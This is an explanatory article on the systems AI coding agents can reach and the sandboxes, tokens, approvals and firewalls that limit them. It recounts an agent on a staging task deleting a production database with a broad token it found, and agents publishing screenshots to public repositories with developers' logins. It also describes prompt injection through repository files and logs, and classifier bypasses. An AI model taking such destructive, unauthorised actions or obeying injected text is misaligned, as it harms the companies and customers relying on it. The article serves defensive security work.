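# What AI coding agents can reach: repositories, build pipelines, infrastructure state, clusters and secrets managers

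## Where a coding agent's access comes from

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, run commands and call services to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. These agents work inside systems that software teams had already built for people and fixed scripts, such as the repository that holds the code, the pipeline that tests and releases it, and the machines that run it. An agent's reach is everything its permissions, credentials and network access let it read, change or trigger in those systems.

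### The action loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and finds that their harnesses differ enormously in size and safety controls. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is a command shell, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox on each of three operating systems. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can use.

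A coding agent runs on a short loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives the same loop as a ten-line algorithm. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

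The model reaches files and servers only through the harness and its commands, so any limits on those also limit the model. The loop also puts every tool's output into the same prompt as the user's request, no matter who wrote that output. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model takes text from an untrusted source as an instruction.

An agent can also get tools from outside its harness through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. Each server declares what it supports, such as tools, data resources and prompt templates (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, GitHub enables two servers for that agent by default, one for GitHub itself and one, Playwright, for controlling a web browser. Each server a team adds can widen the agent's reach, and restrictions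 on the agent's shell may not cover it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. Codex does stop for a person's approval when an MCP tool is labelled destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, but that safeguard depends on the server's author labelling the tool correctly.

### Permissions, credentials and network

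When a harness starts a command, its environment gives the command access that nobody chose for the task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this access ambient authority. The paper describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the authority available in that environment. It attributes the risk to authority that exceeds what the task requires and is exercised through the tools.

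Part of that authority comes from the permissions of the agent's process. The operating system decides which files a program may open based on the account it runs under, which on a developer's computer is usually the developer's own. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "any command you could run" among the things the agent can use.

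Credentials let an agent reach systems beyond the machine it runs on. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity, and a remote service generally has no other evidence of who is making a request. If a key permits deployment, any program that can use the key can deploy. OpenAI warns developers that code written by an agent can read a key placed in the agent's environment. It advises keeping credentials for other companies' services outside that environment and using a broker, a separate program that adds the secret to approved outgoing requests.

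Network access determines which of those credentials are useful, since a process can't use a database password if it can't connect to the database. It also determines where the agent can send data. According to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*, the company limits Copilot's internet access by default because the agent could leak code or other sensitive information, either through surprising behaviour of its own or through malicious instructions.

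Most systems have separate permissions for reading, changing and triggering, so an agent may have one without the others. Wiesen explains that Codex, in its default mode on a developer's machine, can read files almost anywhere but write only in its working folder. Triggering is easier to overlook because the agent doesn't change any files. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, read access to GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, lets Anthropic's app view past runs and their logs, and write access lets it run them again. If a past run was a deployment, write access may therefore let the app deploy. Claude Code can undo its file edits from snapshots, but Anthropic points out that these don't cover what an agent does to a remote database or a deployment.

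### Five systems and one failed deployment

Suppose a developer at a small online bicycle parts shop asks an agent to find out why last night's release failed and fix it.

The agent starts in the **repository**, which stores the shop's code and the history of every change. Teams usually keep the configuration of their other systems there too. A change normally arrives as a pull request, a proposal that is reviewed before someone merges it. The agent reads the recent history and finds that yesterday's pull request moved the shop to a new database.

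Next the agent reads the log of the failed run in the **pipeline**, the automation that builds, tests and deploys software when code changes. A repository file called a workflow defines what the pipeline runs and which events trigger it, and a machine called a runner carries out the steps. The log shows that the tests passed but the deployment step timed out waiting for the new version to start.

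The shop runs on a group of machines, or cluster, under Kubernetes, a system that places programs on machines and restarts them when they fail. Programs inspect and change the cluster through the **cluster API**. The agent uses this API to read the new version's status and logs, and finds that the checkout service starts, fails to log in to the database, stops and starts again. If its credential had more permissions, the agent could also use the API to change or delete the service.

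The agent reads the **state file** to see which database the shop now has. The team describes its servers and databases in code, and a tool called Terraform creates them to match. The state file is Terraform's record of the real resources it manages, and it can also contain passwords.

The password for the new database should come from the **secrets manager**, a service that stores secrets, releases them according to rules, and keeps a log. The agent lists the names of the entries, without their values, and finds that the new password is stored under a new name, while the shop's configuration still refers to the old name.

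The fix is a one-line configuration change. The agent makes it on a separate branch of the repository and opens a pull request, and the pipeline deploys the corrected shop only after a developer merges it. The agent has read from all five systems but changed only the repository. A credential with write access to the cluster would have let it edit the running service directly, which would have been quicker, but no reviewer would have seen the change first.

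### Direct and indirect reach

An agent's direct reach is what it can do with its own process and credentials. Its indirect reach is what a more powerful system will do because of something the agent wrote. For example, the bicycle shop's agent might hold no cluster credential, but if it can edit the deployment script and the pipeline later runs that script with the pipeline's credentials, the agent can still affect the cluster.

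Goel calls this effect privilege amplification and tested it along with three other risks. The experiment ran a small agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, through four artificial scenarios, ten times each without a safeguard and ten times each with one. In the pipeline scenario, scripts sent secrets out in all ten unprotected runs and in none of the ten with a policy check. The pipeline software worked as designed, so secrets can leak this way without a flaw in it. Eighty runs of one model cannot show how often this happens in real companies.

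Some teams use Atlantis or similar tools, which run infrastructure changes when someone comments on a pull request. Claude Code can reply to reviewers' comments by itself, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* warns that such a reply can trigger this automation. The company suggests turning the feature off in repositories where a comment can deploy infrastructure.

One remedy is to require a person's approval before a system runs what the agent writes. GitHub says that, by default, workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access to the repository has reviewed the code and approved the run. This is because workflows can be privileged, according to GitHub's *Configuring agent settings*. Repository administrators can turn this protection off.

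The identity an agent uses to push code can also determine whether the pipeline runs it, even when the commit is identical. When a pipeline job pushes code with the token GitHub issues to it, the push does not start another workflow, a rule meant to prevent accidental loops. If tests do not run on Claude's commits, Anthropic tells users to have the agent authenticate as Anthropic's GitHub app instead.

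### Where the agent runs, and under whose name

An agent on a **developer's machine** runs under the developer's account and uses what Anthropic calls "your machine's network". Other systems treat it as the developer. When it presents the developer's credentials to the bicycle shop's cluster, for example, the cluster's log records the developer. If the developer can reach all five systems, the agent probably can too, unless it is further restricted.

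An agent in a **vendor's cloud environment** starts with much less access, in a fresh container or virtual machine with a copy of the repository. The sandbox for Mistral's coding agent cannot reach the user's own computer and is deleted when the session ends, according to Mistral's *Sandbox environment*. Vendors also keep credentials away from the agent, in different ways. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that stored secrets are available to the scripts that set up the environment and are removed before the agent starts. Internet access is off by default from that point. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so a password stored as one is not protected in this way. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. A customer that hosts the environment itself is responsible for isolating it.

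Vendors differ in whose name they put on an agent's work. Copilot's commits list Copilot as the author and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. Claude's replies to reviewers appear under the user's GitHub name, with a label marking them as the agent's. Because Copilot has a separate identity, GitHub can tell its work from the developer's and prevent the person who asked Copilot for a pull request from approving it.

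On a **pipeline runner**, the harness runs as one step in an automated job, alongside whatever the runner gives that job. Claude Code acts there as a GitHub app, with an identity separate from any person's, and needs permission to read and write files, issues and pull requests. But Anthropic's other GitHub features use the same app, and an owner who installs it must accept the full set of permissions. Anthropic notes that a team can create its own app to grant only those three permissions. By default, only users with write access to the repository can start the agent, and other bots cannot. The job's own token covers a single repository and expires by the time the job finishes.

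Copilot cloud agent has features of both a vendor cloud and a runner, since its temporary environment runs on GitHub Actions. A vendor's environment holds the bicycle shop's repository and little more until someone adds credentials, whereas a runner that deploys the shop may already be able to change the cluster.

### Telling the agent and stopping the agent

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The bicycle shop's agent needed to read logs, cluster status, the state file and the names of secrets, and to write to one branch. That list would have been hard to draw up beforehand because nobody knew where the fault lay, and this is a real difficulty with applying the rule to agents. Wiesen ran into it when looking for a sandbox for Codex on Windows. The system's native sandbox suits applications whose needs are known exactly in advance,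 while Codex may call on shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else the work requires. Narrow permissions may also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Goel took away a shell that the task did not need, overreach fell from four runs in ten to none, but completed tasks fell from seven to six. With only ten runs in each condition, the lost task could be chance.

An agent with broad permissions can still change production, the systems that real customers use, even if it is told "do not touch production". That instruction is only text in the prompt, and the model may follow it nearly always and still run a command with an unforeseen effect on production. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code also replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

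Prompt injection is another way for it to fail. The shop's error log might include text that a stranger typed into the order form, and the agent has to read the log to do its job. In Goel's test, the agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine runs out of ten, and filtering the content reduced that only to five. Planted instructions are hard to filter because they are mixed in with material the task requires. In a separate scenario, removing the secrets from the agent's environment cut leaks from ten runs in ten to none. GitHub's filters withhold hidden text from Copilot, along with any comment by a user without write access to the repository. This limits who can attempt an injection but doesn't make the model any better at recognising one.

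A permission that the system enforces applies regardless of what the model has read. If the cluster API rejects changes made with the agent's credential, it does so even when the model has lost its instructions, misinterpreted them or followed new ones from an outside party.

Some controls don't fully enforce the limits they appear to set. Wiesen's first Windows sandbox had the operating system check every file write, but it discouraged network use only through program settings. Wiesen calls that part "advisory" and judged it too weak, since even harmless programs might ignore the settings. The redesign runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows user, and the firewall blocks that user's outgoing traffic. Copilot administrators can list files for Copilot to ignore, but according to GitHub, the cloud agent doesn't apply the list and can see and edit those files.

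A hook is a user-supplied command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, for instance before each tool call, and it can block the call. *YUL* (2026) contrasts hooks with prompting, because the harness runs the hook every time, regardless of the model's judgement. After a refusal, the model receives the hook's message and can try a different call, so a hook stops only the calls its author has set it to refuse.

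The bicycle shop could enforce "do not touch production" by giving the agent a cluster credential that allows it to read status and logs but not change anything. The credential that allows changes would stay with the pipeline. Because the agent can propose edits to the pipeline's files, the team would also have to make sure that no edited workflow runs with that credential until a person has reviewed it.

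## Credentials on the developer's machine

An agent that a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's account, so it can use most of the logins on the machine unless someone restricts it. At the bicycle parts shop, those logins might cover the test database, the cloud provider and GitHub, even if the task is to correct a spelling mistake on the checkout page.

### What the agent inherits

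Settings files on a developer's machine often hold database passwords and keys for paid services, because the program under development needs them to run. Environment variables are named values that a program normally passes to every program it starts, so a key that the developer loads into the terminal before starting the agent there reaches the agent and the commands it runs. Command-line tools for cloud services usually save the developer's login session, so later commands can use it without a password.

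Some teams also put keys in an agent's instruction file, which holds project notes such as coding conventions. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding live keys in these files. Agents read these files at the start of every session, so any key in them is in the model's prompt before work begins. Radware sells security products, as do most of the companies that have counted leaked secrets.

An agent can use a saved login without ever reading the credential, because the command-line tool supplies it. Hiding secrets from the model therefore prevents some leaks but doesn't limit what the agent can do with the logins. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes a large case of this kind, in which developers at over 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. Many developers ask an agent to attach before-and-after screenshots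 to a pull request. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures (Heaton, 2026, *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*), so the agents used the developers' logins to create new public repositories for the screenshots and linked to them. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which a company's checks on its own repositories don't cover.

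### How a secret spreads

Suppose the bicycle shop's developer asks the agent why an order is missing from the test database. To find the database's address, the agent opens a settings file that also contains the password. The password is now in the prompt, which the harness sends to the company that runs the model. The model then writes a command that logs in to the database, with the password inside it. That command goes into the session's transcript, and perhaps into a log. If the developer permanently approves the command, the harness may also save it in its own settings file. A later commit can add the transcript or that settings file to the repository, and the password then reaches every clone and fork.

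Deleting the password from the original file leaves the other copies in place. Changing the password, which security teams call rotating it, is the reliable remedy because the copies then stop working.

A rule that blocks network access for the agent's commands does not stop the password from reaching the model's provider, because the harness itself sends the prompt. Developers also hand over secrets directly. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* gives the example of someone who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask what is wrong with it. The article, from a company that sells code-checking tools, also reports that a researcher found xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' whole repositories to cloud storage. The upload included, in readable form, a test key and a database password that the researcher had planted.

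### Apiiro's study of "don't ask again"

Claude Code normally asks the developer before it runs a shell command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a local settings file in the project folder and later runs the command without asking. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) explains that the rule is sometimes a general pattern but often the full command, word for word. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening a settings file for a routine clean-up and finding 37 credentials in it.

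Apiiro, which sells software security products, measured how often such files become public. From 1 to 3 November 2026, its researchers searched public code on GitHub for copies of the file and for secrets in them. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the fullest account of their method, and its counts agree with those in Cornelißen's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026).

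| Where Apiiro looked | Files searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Earlier versions of that file | – | 734 further secrets in 509 repositories |
| Settings files that teams share on purpose | 76,011 | secrets in 298 files |
| All of these, plus agent transcripts and similar files | – | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

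*The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports a total of 2,539 secrets. Of these, 1,379 are in 1,122 local settings files and 1,160 are elsewhere. Some press accounts give other totals because they confuse files with secrets. For example, InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which would make 2,282.

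Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys (636 of the 1,379) or if it was a password or token next to the address of a publicly reachable machine (743). The researchers did not try any of the credentials, so the total may include some that no longer work, but one organisation they notified confirmed that its key was live. The largest group was 379 database passwords. Apiiro traced files to 63 organisations, and the most serious finds included the owner password for a medical-records database.

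About 1.1% of the current copies held a secret, but the share rises with file size. According to Cornelißen, one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. This would be expected if secrets accumulate as a developer approves more commands.

Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent Claude models and attributes it to the harness. It compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one it confirmed to save full approved commands in a project file by default.

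Lakera, also a security company, did an earlier count on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and describes the same mechanism in *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*. It scanned roughly 46,500 packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of those files, or one in 13, held live credentials. That rate is much higher than on GitHub, but the two companies searched different places and used different tests for what counts as a secret.

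### Why the file became public, and Anthropic's response

Claude Code's local settings file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. Git, the program that records a repository's history, skips files on an ignore list. When Claude Code first writes the settings file in a repository, it adds the file to the developer's personal ignore list, but not to the project's own list, which travels with the code. The protection is therefore missing when someone copies the project to another computer, and it may be missing when a folder becomes a repository only after the file exists. Ignore lists also have no effect on files Git already tracks, so once someone has committed the settings file, later commits can include each newly approved command.

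Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News, and Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) quotes the reply. Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saves and wrote that the team was looking for ways to prevent the leaks. Cherny also argued that, because Claude Code adds the file to an ignore list when creating it, "the files were manually created and checked in".

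The ignore rule can fail without anyone adding the file by hand, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 affected repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author label doesn't prove this, because a developer can choose the files for a commit that Claude helps write, but it makes it unlikely that developers added the file by hand in every case.

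Users had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. By 8 November 2026 Anthropic had named a basic secret scan as one possible fix but had given no date.

Apiiro advises rotating every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up the repository. Half of the affected repositories had exposed a secret for at least 217 days, and IT Post adds that 211 forks contained the same secrets as the originals. Cornelißen recommends that commands refer to an environment variable filled from a secrets manager, so that a saved rule contains the variable's name instead of the password.

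### Secrets in AI-assisted commits

Secrets also end up in repositories through ordinary code, as they did long before coding agents existed. GitGuardian publishes the largest regular count, though it sells tools for finding leaked secrets and so benefits when the problem looks large. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Secrets leaked in 3.2% of the commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

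The second comparison does not show that the agent caused the difference. A co-author label does not record whether the person or the agent put the key in the code. Developers may also use Claude Code more for new projects that connect to many outside services, and such projects have more keys to leak.

According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), public commits grew by 42.7% in the same year, faster than the number of leaked secrets, so the average commit leaked slightly fewer secrets than in 2024. But the total number of leaked secrets still rose, and the total is what matters to a company that has to find and replace its leaked keys.

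Companies are slow to replace credentials. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. An old key that an agent copies into a new file may therefore still grant access.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It used a token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, along with the backups attached to that volume.

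The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. Crane writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting the volume, using a token it had found. The company hadn't realised that the token allowed this. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation. A model writes such an explanation after the event and can be wrong about why it acted.

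Railway's statements support the central facts. The company told Business Insider that it had recovered the data, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Railway's founder, Jake Cooper, said the request had gone through an old interface, which the company has since patched.

The agent's task concerned only staging, but the token also worked on production. Railway would have refused the request if the token had been valid only for staging, whatever the agent had concluded about the mismatch. Backups stored outside the volume would have limited the damage.

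### Sandboxes and separate accounts

Operating-system sandboxes are among the strongest safeguards on a developer's machine, because a prompt injection cannot change their rules. But a sandbox protects credentials only if its rules restrict reading. Codex's default rules mainly restrict writing, so they protect the developer's other projects from unwanted edits but leave many credential files readable. The sandbox also has to cover every tool. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that the version of Claude Code for pipelines removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool lacked the same protection and could obtain a key. Anthropic has since fixed this.

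A virtual machine separates the agent more thoroughly, because it starts without the developer's files and logins. Anthropic recommends one for running scripts and making tool calls, especially when the agent deals with outside web services, but cautions that no system is completely immune to attack. But once the developer signs in to the cloud provider inside the virtual machine, the agent has that login too.

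A separate account can also let the system limit the agent's access. On the developer's machine, the agent can run as its own operating-system user, as Codex's commands do in the redesigned Windows sandbox, and the system can then deny it access to the developer's private files. On a remote service, the agent can have its own credential with fewer permissions than the developer's. GitHub does this for its Copilot coding agent and revokes the agent's token when the session ends.

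The two measures work best together. If the bicycle shop gives the agent a token that works only for staging but still runs the agent under the developer's account, the agent can also use the developer's saved production login.

### Exclusion rules

A file exclusion rule lists files that an agent's harness should leave alone. If only the harness's file-reading tool checks the rule, a shell command or test script can still open those files unless the operating system also denies access. Some products, such as Copilot's cloud agent, don't apply exclusion lists at all. A line in the instruction file saying not to open credential files is weaker than an enforced rule, because it works only if the model follows it.

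Claude Code's settings can come from the user, the project, the local machine or the organisation, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. A company can therefore deploy common rules instead of relying on each developer to write them. But moving a credential off the machine protects it better than a rule against reading it does.

### Approval prompts and the habit of approving

With an approval prompt, the harness holds the command until the developer answers, and the model cannot skip that step. The argument for prompts is that the developer often knows something the model doesn't, for example that the database with the odd name is the one real customers use. The first item in Anthropic's advice on working with untrusted content is to review commands before approving them.

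The argument against approval prompts is that most commands in a long session are harmless, so developers get used to saying yes without paying attention. Apiiro's results are indirect evidence of this, because the saved commands contained plain-text passwords that were presumably on the screen when developers approved the commands. But some developers may have noticed the passwords and assumed that the file would stay private, so the results don't distinguish inattention from misplaced trust.

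Permanent approvals reduce the number of prompts but carry risks. A rule that approves one exact command is narrow, but it can store a secret contained in that command. A rule that approves a family of commands, which Cornelißen recommends, avoids storing the details of each command but lets the agent run any command in that family without review.

Cherny responded that permission rules are "old hat" and that everyone should use auto mode, in which classifiers handle the routine prompts. Auto mode interrupts developers less, but it replaces their judgement with a program's, which can also be wrong. Cornelißen doubts that it solves everything and cites an August 2026 report of a prompt injection that defeated it. Auto mode also doesn't fully solve the storage problem. TechSpot reports that Cherny replied "good catch" to a Hacker News reader who remarked that it can still save sensitive commands.

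Approval prompts are probably best kept for the few actions that nobody can undo. GitHub makes it a principle that its own agents may not start an irreversible change without a person's involvement. When the action is deleting a database, the hosting service is a better place for the check than the harness, because the check then applies to every program that holds the token.

### Scanning before a commit

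A secret scanner searches files for values that look like credentials. If it runs before each commit, it can block the commit while the secret is still only on the developer's machine. This check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it only catches secrets the scanner recognises.

Apiiro ran two widely used scanners on the 1,122 settings files it had identified. Gitleaks flagged 564 of them and TruffleHog 643, according to IT Post. Both scanners flagged the same 300 files, and neither flagged 215, so together they caught about 81%. The scanners do well with keys that have a fixed format, but a password inside a command can look like any other word. Apiiro chose the files because they held secrets that its own method could find, so the scanners' results on ordinary code may differ. Text scanners also miss secrets in images, which is one reason the screenshots in Glow's study went unnoticed,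 as Heaton points out.

Cornelißen advises teams to include agents' own folders and the repository's history in their scans, and to test whether their scanner recognises passwords in commands. The person or agent making the commit can usually skip or turn off a scan on the developer's machine, so a team that wants to enforce the scan has to repeat it on the server that receives the code.

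## Source repositories

Most coding tasks end in a change to a repository, so an agent usually needs some write access there even when it has none to the other four systems. The repository also holds the files that control those systems. The risk of write access therefore depends on which files the agent can change and who must approve a change before it takes effect.

### What a repository contains

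Git stores a project as a series of commits, which are recorded snapshots of its files. An agent that can read the repository can normally read the old commits too. If a bicycle shop deleted a supplier's price list from its repository two years ago, the agent can still find it in the history, along with any password that someone once committed.

GitHub grants read access to whole repositories, not single files. A team that wants to keep a folder from an agent can store it in another repository, but moving it there later leaves earlier versions in the original repository's history. Otherwise, the team has to rely on the harness to skip the folder. Copilot's desktop app and command-line tool now apply administrators' lists of excluded files, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026), but Copilot's cloud agent does not.

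A GitHub repository also holds issues, which are bug reports and requests, and comments on pull requests. Almost anyone with a GitHub account can write these in a public repository, so an agent that works through the open issues is reading text from strangers.

Some files in a repository direct machines, such as the workflow files that the pipeline follows and the instruction files that agents read at the start of a task. Teams using GitHub Copilot can also add skills, which combine instructions with scripts for a particular kind of task, and a setup file with the steps for preparing Copilot's machine.

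### Workflow files and instruction files

If the shop's agent makes a mistake in the code that displays bicycle bells, the bells page may break. That code runs with the website's permissions, and only after someone has merged and deployed it. A workflow file runs with the pipeline's permissions, which may include the credential for deploying the website, and some workflows start as soon as someone pushes a branch or opens a pull request. GitHub therefore requires a separate permission for a token to change workflow files, so a team can withhold it and still let the agent edit other code.

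Every agent that starts a task in a repository reads its instruction file, including agents that run on developers' own machines with the developers' logins. Someone who can edit the file can therefore influence agents that have far more access than that person has. Researchers have tested agents on instruction files supplied by outsiders, but a line written in good faith can also do damage. If the file names a test database that has since become the production database, each new agent may run its tests on customers' orders. Reviewers may also read instruction files less carefully than code because the files look like documentation.

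### From reading to changing settings

An agent using a developer's login can read every repository the developer can open. GitHub's fine-grained tokens cover only the repositories selected for them, with separate permissions for code, issues, pull requests and other areas. With a token limited to the shop's repository, the shop's agent could read the shop's code but not the company's private payroll repository.

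Pushing uploads commits to a branch, a separate line of work within the repository. The shop deploys from its main branch, so a push to any other branch doesn't change the live site by itself. But write permission covers every branch, including the main one. The team therefore makes main a protected branch that requires pull requests, so GitHub rejects direct pushes to it.

Opening a pull request takes less access than pushing. An outsider can copy a public repository, change the copy (called a fork) and propose the change from there. An agent could do the same without write access to the original.

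Under a required-review rule, GitHub won't merge a pull request until a set number of people with write access, not counting its author, have approved it. Token permissions are a poor way to control approvals, because the permission that lets a token open pull requests also lets it approve other people's. If an agent uses a developer's login, GitHub records its approval as the developer's, so an approval from a second account doesn't prove that a second person reviewed the change. Giving the agent its own identity keeps its approvals distinct from the developer's.

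Under a code-owner rule, a file in the repository assigns folders to people or teams, and a pull request that changes a folder needs approval from one of its owners. The shop could make its lead developer the owner of the workflow files, the instruction files and the ownership file itself. GitHub reads the ownership file from the branch the pull request would merge into, so editing that file in a pull request doesn't change who has to approve it.

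By default, an approval can remain valid after the author pushes more commits. This matters for agents because they often push again in response to a comment. GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when new commits arrive.

Merging adds the change to the main branch. An agent with permission to write code can also merge its own work unless the branch's rules prevent it. These rules can require reviews and that certain tests pass.

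Anyone who can change the repository's settings can remove all these rules or exempt an account from them. GitHub's older branch protection rules also exempt administrators by default. An agent running under an administrator's login may therefore get past rules that stop everyone else, and few coding tasks need that level of access.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent works on a temporary machine for up to 59 minutes and delivers its work as a branch or pull request. GitHub built many of the limits above into the product. GitHub's *Application card* and the company's other documentation give these defaults:

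| Step or resource | Default for Copilot cloud agent | What a team can change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | Only users with write access can start one | A setting lets other users' actions start automations |
| Repositories | One per task | MCP settings can let it read from others |
| Pushing | One branch per task | – |
| Approving and merging | The agent can do neither | – |
| Workflow runs | They wait for a user with write access | Administrators can remove the wait |
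| Secrets | It receives only those added to its own environment | The team chooses what to add |
| Internet | A firewall allows listed addresses | Administrators can add addresses or turn it off |

**Who can start Copilot.** A person can start Copilot by assigning it an issue or mentioning Copilot in a comment. Copilot can also run as an automation, on a schedule or in response to events such as a new issue. Since August 2026, a comment containing chosen text can also start an automation (GitHub, 2026). Any user with write access can create automations. GitHub describes a setting that restricts triggers to users with write access. If administrators turn it off, a stranger's issue in a public repository could start the agent. The automation's creator selects its tools, according to GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), so if strangers can start an automation,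 a team could restrict it to updating labels.

A program that starts Copilot may need more access than Copilot has. GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*, a guide to starting the agent from an automated workflow, calls for a token that can read and write code, issues, pull requests and pipeline runs. Copilot can push to one branch, but the token can push to any branch whose rules allow it, so the workflow that holds the token needs at least as much protection as the agent. According to GitHub, owners can also exclude a repository from the agent.

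If someone mentions Copilot on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch. It can't run `git push` and has only a simple push operation that GitHub provides. The repository's branch rules also apply to it.

A rule that Copilot can't satisfy, such as one that accepts commits only from named authors, blocks it from the repository. Administrators can exempt Copilot from the set of rules that includes the blocking rule. It is safer to move that rule into its own set first, so that the exemption doesn't also cover required reviews. Rules that require signed commits used to block Copilot too, but it has signed its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The signature confirms that a commit came from the agent and that nobody has altered it, but not that the code is correct.

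Copilot can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either. Otherwise, one developer could request a change and approve it, and the required-review rule would count this as a review by a second person. In a repository that requires no approvals, the developer who requested the work can presumably still merge it alone.

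GitHub also scans Copilot's code for vulnerabilities, secrets and unsafe dependencies, and a separate Copilot reviewer checks it. These checks can catch bad code, but they don't limit what the agent can do.

**When workflows run.** GitHub holds Copilot's workflow runs for approval because it treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). As a result, the pipeline doesn't test Copilot's code until someone approves the run. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip the approval, though GitHub acknowledges that this carries risk. A team that keeps the approval needs to check the workflow files and the scripts they call before approving a run, because a harmful script would do its damage during the run, even if nobody merged it.

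GitHub passes Copilot only the secrets and variables that someone has added to an environment named for Copilot. Copilot doesn't get the secrets that a team stores for the repository or the whole organisation, which pipeline jobs can use. If a shop adds a key for its payment provider to Copilot's environment, Copilot can do whatever the key allows, so a key that works only in the provider's test system would be a better choice.

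### Copilot's firewall

The firewall limits which outside addresses the agent can contact. It always allows the GitHub addresses that Copilot needs. A recommended list, on by default, adds common sources of software packages and a few other services, and administrators can add more. Allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains, but an entry for a web address can be limited to one path. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot's pull request or comment shows the address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer can investigate.

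According to GitHub, the firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent begins, and it works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution. The setup steps come from a file in the repository, so that file should have a code owner too.

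Organisation administrators can now set the firewall for all their repositories and stop repository administrators from adding addresses, as GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains. By default, repository administrators still control the firewall for their own repositories. The firewall's limits may change, because GitHub (2026) announced in August that the cloud agent would move to a new sandbox no earlier than 28 September.

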